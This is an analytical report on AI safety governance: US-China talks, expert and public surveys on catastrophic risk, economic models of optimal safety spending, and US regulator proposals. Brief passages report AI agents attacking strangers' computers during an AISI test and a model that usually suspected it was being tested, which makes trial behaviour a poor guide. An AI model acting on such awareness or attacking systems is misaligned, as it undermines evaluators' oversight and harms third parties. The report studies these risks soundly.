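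Former American officials make a more self-interested argument for talks between Washington and Beijing. They told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to hold talks but a weak sign of coordination, since each side would benefit from listening and saying little. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a stronger argument from analysts, who saw no major breakthrough at the September summit but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. A working group gives officials a contact on the other side and some idea of how that side thinks, and counting promises doesn't measure either benefit.

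When asked whether the new dialogue with the United States marked a change of policy, China's foreign ministry said that the UN should remain the main channel, with the American talks alongside it (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). The weakness of bilateral talks is that they can start and end with little public notice. The Geneva meeting of 2024 led to nothing, and outsiders cannot judge whether the new talks are doing better unless the participants report on them.

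The Cold War hotline, to which people have compared the new US-China channel on AI, is a useful precedent. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The US and China have announced a channel for AI but no similar agreement on when they must use it. Neither government has publicly committed to warning the other if AI agents in a laboratory in its country attack strangers' computers, as AISI's agents did in July 2026.

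## What surveys of experts and the public show

Surveys can show whether informed people think safety efforts are enough, which can't be learned from budgets or counts of staff and fines. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world of 2035, only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, though the experts may be wrong.

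### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

The most quoted figures come from a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, 15% of those contacted. Most respondents saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

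| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers are not quite consistent. The median probability given for extinction from losing control of AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the general case includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. Naming a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

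The median of 5% also hides how much researchers disagree. The mean was 16.2% (first row of the table), and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance at 10% or more. Economists who use these probabilities to estimate what safety is worth can get an answer three times as large if they use the mean instead of the median.

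The survey is now three years old, and some of its forecasts now look too slow. Respondents expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove theorems worthy of the best mathematics journals. In 2026 Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving the subject for AI safety. According to *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he left partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions another round of the survey in 2024, but researchers were still using the 2023 figures for comparison in 2026.

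A standing panel is a better way to track changing opinions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the organisers repeated a question from the first round, in summer 2025, in the eighth round. Repeating a question helps separate a real change of mind from the effect of new wording.

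In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities is a mistake because it treats them as forecasters and conceals their uncertainty. In mid-2024 they instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%).

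This result is consistent with the earlier one, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem. The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers, since they counted alignment and control (4%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Combining all three would give up to 8%, not far behind malicious use. Still, their survey is good evidence that extinction did not dominate researchers' concerns in 2024. In the same survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

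### More priority, but how much more?

Researchers agree more about safety research than about the size of the risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to reducing AI risk and 12% wanted less. By 2023, the share wanting more was 70%. The definition of safety research covered work aimed mainly at reducing risk, with examples ranging from making models easier to interpret to studying existential risks. AI Impacts also tried a version that mentioned bias and fairness, but this made no significant difference to the results.

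The 70% figure doesn't measure how much more safety research respondents want. A researcher who wants 10% more and one who wants ten times as much both count toward it. Respondents also answered relative to what they believed the level of effort was at the time. That effort has since grown, as the rising share of safety papers shows, so some people who wanted more in 2023 might be satisfied now, while others might think the need has grown faster.

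It is also easy to favor more safety research when nothing has to be given up for it. When Grace and colleagues asked about the alignment problem, more than half of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. A researcher could hold both views and still oppose moving money from other AI research to safety.

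A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), received replies from about a tenth of the 1,090 experts contacted. Of these respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned tended to know least about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning about AI safety may make people more worried, or worried people may read more about it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that sceptics would change their minds if they studied the arguments.

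Opinion on the pace of AI may have moved further. In 2023, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said the same of faster progress. In November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026). The difference may come partly from the questions, because the 2023 question covered all AI progress, not just frontier development.

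In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 93% of the 42 experts who completed the cybersecurity portion favoured mandatory rules to reduce cyber risks from AI. The sample is small, but the question was about a specific type of rule and risk, so the result is more useful to legislators than general support for more safety.

### How selection and wording move the answers

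*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard University event on the dangers of AI. They answered almost the same question as AI Impacts' first group. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' 5%. People who attend such events are probably more worried than average. The Harvard question also specified "unimpeded" AI advances and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had improved a great deal between the two surveys.

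Surveys of researchers have a milder version of this problem, because most people invited don't respond. In AI Impacts' survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes from human-level AI. The share among everyone invited would be about 6% if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower figure, and 91% if they would all have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is likely. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but that is only indirect evidence about nonrespondents' opinions.

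Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism, a movement increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The concern about who ran the survey is reasonable, but critics' surveys also have low response rates. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in their analysis were 4.3% of those invited.

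Wording can matter even more than selection. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million, which is about the difference between 5% and one in 20 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but a median of 5% is still not a measurement of the risk.

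Petitions and individual warnings are not samples, so they don't show what colleagues who stayed silent believe. They still matter because the people making them know the technology and may have something to lose by speaking. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high."

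### What the public wants

American polls from autumn 2026 found broad support for controls on AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% in the same poll thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Like the researchers, though, Americans worried more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself turning on humanity.

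How far Americans want to go in restricting AI depends on the options a poll gives them. A poll for *Politico* asked 2,064 adults to choose between pausing AI, because it is already "good enough", and continuing development for the sake of its benefits. A pause won by 48% to 31%, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it, and neither of *Politico*'s options fits that view. Support was higher still for a bill from two progressive lawmakers to ban superintelligent AI, which Common Dreams reports was backed by 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. However, respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a proposal in a poll, and many will not have thought about what a ban would prevent.

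In the *Politico* poll, 17% of respondents also called it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Some may have meant this literally, but others were probably expressing alarm or distrust of the companies, so the public's estimates of risk need careful reading.

Americans want the government to act but have little confidence in the people who would do it. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 55% of people in the median country trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 89% in India, 44% in the US and 22% in Greece. These answers partly reflect how people feel about their government in general, so high trust is not evidence of good regulation.

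In Britain, a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics found that 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A year later, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of the researchers they surveyed thought so. Both groups nevertheless chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. They differed much more over the benefits, with more than a third of the public expecting AI to have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

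### Why informed people disagree

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for expecting low catastrophic risk in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to include important technologies such as electricity and the internet, and argue that even powerful technologies change the world slowly. A laboratory may develop a new method in months, but businesses then have to turn it into products, and hospitals and banks have to reorganise their work around those products. This can take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to find and correct faults.

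Narayanan and Kapoor also think that intelligence alone does not give an AI system power. The system needs access to money, machines or networks, and they expect organisations to withhold that access until the system has proved reliable in less important work. They think limited permissions, monitoring and ways to shut a system down would contain many of the remaining failures. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who can build advanced AI, because restrictions concentrate the technology in a few companies. They also reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy, because there is no record of similar events to calculate them from.

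The AI Futures Project, which estimated the effect of Anthropic's training delay, disagrees. Its members replied in 2025 that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies because people can start using it without new equipment or their employer's permission. Slow adoption in hospitals would also offer little protection if the dangerous step happened inside an AI company, where researchers can use a new model as soon as it is ready. Competition gives companies a reason to trust their systems too early.

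Evidence from 2026 has weakened the argument that AI systems will have to earn people's trust. GPT-6.2 Astra usually suspected that AISI was testing it, so good behaviour in a trial may not predict behaviour in more important work. Organisations also do not always withhold access. AISI had given its agents open internet access before the July incident, though only for a test.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, traces academics' habit of caution about predictions to the "AI winters", when earlier overpromising had given the field a bad name. But it adds that researchers now struggle to name a concrete task that AI will surely not manage soon. Gowers, who is less certain than either camp, joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

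Debate does not necessarily narrow disagreement about AI risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate the risk for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, little changed from the start. But when the institute asked about a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and whether people would have time to respond.

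Narayanan and Kapoor have since written an article with members of the AI Futures Project. The two groups agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need more capacity to follow what AI companies are doing. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still think governments are doing too little to follow these companies.

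## Economic models of how much safety effort is enough

Most researchers want more safety research, but measuring the shortfall requires a standard for how much is enough. Existing standards range from round fractions based on judgement to economic models that compare the cost of safety with the lives it might save.

### The one-third rule

The best-known rule of thumb is from a 2024 article in *Science*, where Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, contains a 2023 statement that asks developers for the same minimum share and governments for at least the same proportion. Bengio and Russell backed both documents, so the 2023 statement adds little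 independent support.

The *Science* article argues for spending more because safety problems probably won't disappear as models grow, few people have worked on many of them, and being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. But these reasons would support a tenth or a half just as well as a third. The article's only explanation of the number is that a third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". That sentence cites a 2021 paper on unsolved safety problems, and the article shows no calculation.

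The rule also does not account for the size of the risk. A company would have to spend the same third on safety whether its models had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe or a one-in-ten chance. If it doubled its research budget, it would have to double its safety spending too, even if the safety problems had not changed.

A fixed share is at least easy to state, and it keeps safety spending from falling behind as budgets grow. For OpenAI, a third of research and development spending in 2025 would have been about $4.3 billion. Anthropic spends an estimated 6% of its research compute on safety and would have to raise that share more than fivefold to reach a third. The Anthropic comparison is rough because a budget also includes salaries and the rule also counts work on ethical use.

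### Jones's calculation

Economists usually start by estimating the benefit of reducing the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) treats an AI catastrophe like any other danger to life and asks what people would pay to reduce it. US agencies use about $10 million as the value of a statistical life, the amount policymakers consider worth spending to prevent one expected death. This value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

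Jones, an economist at Stanford University, then supposes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Avoiding that risk is worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than a year's GDP per person in the US, about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP per person, which Jones rounds to 5%. The calculation counts only people alive today, so it doesn't require anyone to care about future generations.

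For comparison, Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is a ceiling, because it is what removing the whole risk would be worth, and no budget can be sure of doing that. The right amount depends on how much each extra dollar lowers the risk. In Jones's model, a typical person has income y and spends x of it on safety over a period of T years. At the end of the period, a catastrophe happens with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

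u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming what is left, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future by 1% a year. Spending is at its best level when the satisfaction lost by giving up one more dollar equals the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this condition as

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

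where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones takes 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v, all of which he considers cautious, and gets about 1.8% of GDP.

For his full results, Jones needs a curve that links spending to risk. He assumes

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αx))

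where δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, money can remove half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The risk would then be 0.75%, and a second year's GDP would bring it down to 0.625%. With a period of ten years, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present population, it rises to 29.5%.

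Jones also gives a condition for spending nothing, which is approximately

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, and W is the value of avoiding all the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If the risk were ten times smaller, or the spending five times less effective, the best amount would be zero.

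Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random from chosen ranges, such as 0–2% for the risk. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65.1% of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%. When Jones widened the range for the risk to 0–10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so the 33.1% is not the probability that safety spending is pointless.

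### Checking the yearly figures

Jones's yearly amounts are too high for his own assumptions. The table compares what a person would pay over the ten years with the value of the reduction in risk. It uses a GDP per person of $85,000 and values a life at $10 million.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk before and after | Cost per person over ten years | Value of the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
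| Baseline | 15.8% | 1% to 0.67% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| Half the risk | 8.3% | 0.5% to 0.39% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Twice the risk | 23.2% | 2% to 1.20% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 1% to 0.93% | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 1% to 0.93% | $61,000 | $7,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 1% to 0.57% | $106,000 | $43,000 |

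In every row of the table, people pay more than the risk reduction is worth to them. In the baseline, they pay $134,000 to cut a risk by a third, although eliminating it would be worth only $100,000.

The cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones counts ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of the cost. If people bear the cost in all ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The same correction lowers the shorter formula's result from 1.8% to about 0.2% and means the simulations also overstate the best level of spending.

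Heavy spending can still be justified after the correction if the risk is higher. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, some spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer AI researchers gave in 2023, the best level of spending is about 8% of GDP a year.

The effectiveness of spending matters even more, and nobody has measured it. The next table keeps the risk at 1%, counts the cost in every year, and varies the spending needed to remove half of the removable risk. US GDP is about $31 trillion.

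| Cost of removing half of the removable risk | Best US spending a year |
|---|---|
| $31 trillion (Jones's baseline) | Zero |
| $3.1 trillion | $630 billion |
| $310 billion | $170 billion |
| $31 billion | $27 billion |
| $3.1 billion | $4 billion |

As safety work gets cheaper, the best budget first rises because the work becomes worth buying, then falls because the work needs less money. A large shortfall therefore requires safety work to be effective enough to be worth buying but still expensive. Jones's baseline is also an odd guide to the effect of the first few billion dollars, since it describes the effect of spending a country's entire income for a year.

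### Gan's model of compute

Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Li Gan of Texas A&M University, also considers who should bear the burden of safety research, but measures that burden in computing power and lost services.

A developer can use its compute to serve customers, make its models more capable or make them safer. Gan's baseline assumes that 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. The model covers the time between the first AI system that can automate coding and one that outperforms top experts, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, a catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control.

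Risk builds up in two ways. Every month spent at a dangerous level of capability adds some, and so does every advance to a higher level. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk:

risk at a given moment = (risk from present capability + risk from advancing) × e^(−safety knowledge)

In the baseline, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns from added compute. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

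Gan then imagines a regulator who wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting what customers lose. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no new capability can arrive more than a year late. If the extra safety compute comes from customers and the shares stay constant, safety gets 14.8% of compute and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

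Doing more of the safety research early is better because knowledge gained early protects more of the period. In the best such plan that Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and is back to 5% halfway through the advance in capability. This plan lowers the probability to 51% if it starts at 75%, and to 14% if it starts at 25%.

These probabilities come from a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25% is a lower case that Gan added. Gan also used that example to set the assumed effectiveness of safety research, with a 12-month pause at the start cutting the probability from 75% to 40%. Both drops therefore reflect the same assumption. The total hazard, meaning the risk added up over the whole period, falls by about 49% in each case.

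Another assumption is that the danger ends after the 18 months. When Gan let the danger continue, a plan with constant shares and the same limit on lost services left the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

Whether customers should give up compute for safety work depends partly on what happens to the compute that capability research no longer needs when development ends. Taking compute from customers keeps development on schedule. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to risk and delays better models. If customers could use all the freed compute immediately, they would lose a lot by waiting, so they are better off giving up some services during development. If the freed compute could not serve them, a delay would do less harm, and capability research should contribute too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers'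 share of compute after development is 63.5%.

That threshold is sensitive to how much customers value extra service, ranging from 37% to 240% under the alternatives Gan tabulates. Above 100%, capability research is always the cheaper source of compute. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that the company should take extra safety compute from capability research, because paying customers account for so little of its compute spending. However, the remaining spending is not all on research, so research's share may be too low to support this conclusion.

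Gan's best early-spending plan gives safety more than 40% of all research compute at first but only 9% later, so the one-third rule would give safety too little at the start and more than the plan uses by the end. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* similarly argues that donors should probably be spending more now. Some earlier work had advised patient donors to invest their money and give it later.

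Neither model fully determines how much safety effort is enough. Gan estimates what a sacrifice of a given size would achieve, but not how large it should be. Jones puts a value on the lives at stake but has to assume how effective the spending would be.

### The factor-of-1,000 claim

In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used Jones's paper to estimate the shortfall. Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000. The post gives Jones's recommendation as 1–8% of US GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. It compares this with global safety spending of just over $100 million in 2024 and concludes that the US alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount.

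The figures for both recommended and actual spending are unreliable. If 1% of GDP is $290 billion, 8% is $2.3 trillion, not $1.5 trillion. The figure for actual spending was too low even for 2024, when Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Funding has also grown quickly. At 2026 prices, 1% of US GDP is about 170 times the $1.85 billion that Manifund's listed funders expect to give this year. Only spending near the top of the post's range would still be 1,000 times that amount.

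The two sides also measure different things. Jones counts anything that lowers the risk as spending, which could include income that people give up by slowing AI down, much as most of the "spending" on Covid was lost output. The $100 million excludes any such lost income.

Correcting Jones's units weakens the claim further. With a 1% risk, the best US spending in the effectiveness table ranges from nothing to about 340 times the listed funding for 2026, so no row reaches 1,000 times. A higher risk could push the factor past 1,000, but the claim would then depend on that higher estimate rather than on Jones's cautious 1%.

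Jones's reasoning does give good reason to believe the more modest claim that the US should spend more on safety than it does, though it doesn't establish how much more. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so an extra $10 billion of safety spending would pay for itself if it lowered a 1% risk to 0.9997%. Almost anyone who thinks safety work helps at all should expect it to do that well. The claim also fits what Jones told Gilson (2026), that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

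It also doesn't show that safety is the best use of the money. A reader of the post pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell for their cost-effectiveness save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life that Jones uses. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the higher value and count their own citizens. That is a fair answer for a finance ministry, but not for a donor who can give anywhere in the world.

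### How much money the field can use

Another reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked what Jones had assumed about "how much AI risk reduction you get per dollar". He feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, since many people in the field already accuse one another of increasing the danger.

His question is about marginal returns, the benefit from the next dollar. Average returns, the total benefit divided by the total spending, can be high even when marginal returns are low, because the best projects usually get money first. Gan's figures for plans in which only customers pay show the difference. Giving up the first 11.5% of services lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or about 2 percentage points for each 1% given up. Going from 11.5% to 34.5% lowers it to 36%, or 0.65 points for each 1%.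 Going from 34.5% to 69.1% lowers it to 30%, or less than 0.2 points for each 1%. The average over the whole sacrifice is about 0.65 points for each 1%, so someone who looked only at the average would expect nearly four times the actual benefit from the last step.

Returns also fall once a field reaches the limit of what it can absorb, for example because it lacks people. There is some evidence of how close AI safety is to that limit.

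The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, for the first round of its Alignment Project. It shortlisted only 101 after checking them for relevance, feasibility and the ability of the team, and it funded 60. With £27 million available, the funded projects can have cost at most £450,000 each on average. Funding the other 41 at that average would have taken about £18 million more, which is a real shortage but far smaller than the sums in Jones's paper.

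Funders say they are short of people to assess grants and to start projects. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. At those rates, giving away 1% of US GDP would take between 3,000 and 10,000 grantmakers. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support, such as policy advice in neglected countries and some kinds of security software. Both posts are advertisements, so they may exaggerate the need for applicants, but a funder that wants other donors to give more has little reason to claim falsely that it has money it can't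 spend.

The field's capacity to absorb money can grow. Coefficient Giving's commitments to the field roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, and it has since sped up its decisions and begun a programme for more ambitious projects. This growth doesn't show how much good the extra money does, and the main evidence on that is funders' own judgement. Coefficient Giving thinks other donors can still find better grants than its main donor's marginal ones, which suggests that returns have not yet fallen far for everyone. No study has measured how much each extra dollar reduces the risk.

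Safety funding may grow substantially. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the pledges of Anthropic's seven co-founders to donate 80% of their wealth were worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. That is 20 times what the listed funders expect to give in 2026, though the founders may give much of it to other causes.

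*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) describes a scenario in which wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI reaches AI safety. Annual funding rises to $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times the scenario's figure for 2025, but organisations can at first use only $0.92 billion of it responsibly and don't catch up until 2033. The general pattern is plausible, because money can arrive faster than people can train. The $0.92 billion limit is doubtful, since listed funders already expect to give twice that in 2026, although the scenario uses a narrower definition of AI safety.

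Some organisations could hire more people but can't accept the money they are offered. METR told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives, and that it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. If most new money comes from people who own shares in AI companies, the organisations that check those companies may receive the least of it.

Some ways of reducing risk don't need more researchers or grantmakers. Safety teams can use more compute without hiring in proportion, and AI agents already run some of their experiments. Slowing development needs even fewer people, because most of its cost is lost revenue for companies and lost services for customers. A country could therefore give up 1% of its GDP for AI safety long before it could find good uses for $310 billion of research grants.

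## Proposals for stronger national regulators

Stronger regulators would cost far less than the sums in Jones's model. The case for them is clearest in the US. American companies own five of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, but Congress has given no agency the power to inspect their models. American proposals range from a larger budget for the existing testing centre to a ban on the most powerful AI.

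### A larger testing centre

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) in the House on 18 June. It would write the testing centre, then called CAISI, into law, which would make it harder for an administration to dissolve. It would also authorise $20 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the maximum it could receive in 2026. The substitute text before the House Science Committee (2026) gives the commerce secretary three months to appoint a director, a post nobody has held permanently since July.

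The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 a week after its introduction. According to the committee, members also told the centre to develop standards for AI agents and to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both favoured more money. At a hearing in July, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed that the centre could use more resources, and Obernolte repeated that it would need nearly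 $100 million a year (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

Even $20 million is not guaranteed, because an authorisation only sets out what Congress may spend. The money comes from a separate spending law each year. Modern Action, a site that explains bills to the public, lists no action on the bill since the committee vote. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

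The bill would reduce a funding shortfall but not the gap in legal power. Testing would remain voluntary for companies, and the centre could not regulate them. According to Legis1, consumer advocates and progressive Democrats wanted the committee's package of AI bills to include binding rules. But a bill with such rules would probably not have passed 29–0.

### A national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a way around the federal pay cap, which more funding would not remove. The Commerce Department would sponsor a research centre that the government funds and an outside organisation runs, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The centre's staff would not be civil servants. The federation says AI companies often pay new PhD graduates twice the cap and senior researchers at least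 five times the cap.

The laboratory would study how to measure what AI models can do, look for security risks and advise on export controls. A prototype with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

That comparison understates the laboratory's cost. The institute spends about $186,000 per employee, including overheads, which is less than the pay cap the laboratory is meant to avoid. The next table instead uses McAleese's figure of $400,000 per safety specialist and divides each budget among the nine developers in the Index.

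| Option | Budget a year | Money per developer | Staff, if all the money went on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | $1 million | 25 |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | $2 million | 50 |
| His withdrawn amendment | $100 million | $11 million | 250 |
| National laboratory, full version | $130 million | $14 million | 325 |

The withdrawn amendment would have given the American centre slightly more per developer than AISI's planned $9 million, but the bill itself would give it far less.

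Setting up a laboratory takes about 18 months, a long time in AI. The sponsoring department must also show that it knows enough to judge the laboratory's work, so a laboratory could not replace a competent testing centre. The federation acknowledges that some older centres drifted from their missions and that others were micromanaged. The federation's design has a further weakness, since the same institution would help to sell American AI abroad and look for faults in it. That institution would also have no right to demand a model from a developer.

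### Approval before release

American law has no procedure for stopping the release of a dangerous AI model. This is one of its clearest gaps, and a licensing agency would fill it by requiring developers to get permission before release. At present, a developer may release a model unless an official finds both a reason and a legal power to intervene, as the Commerce Department did with export law in June.

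In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a fairly detailed design for a regulator, the *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and address biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. Developers would have to notify the regulator before training such a model, protect it against theft and build in safeguards. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would have to report big customers and verify their identities.

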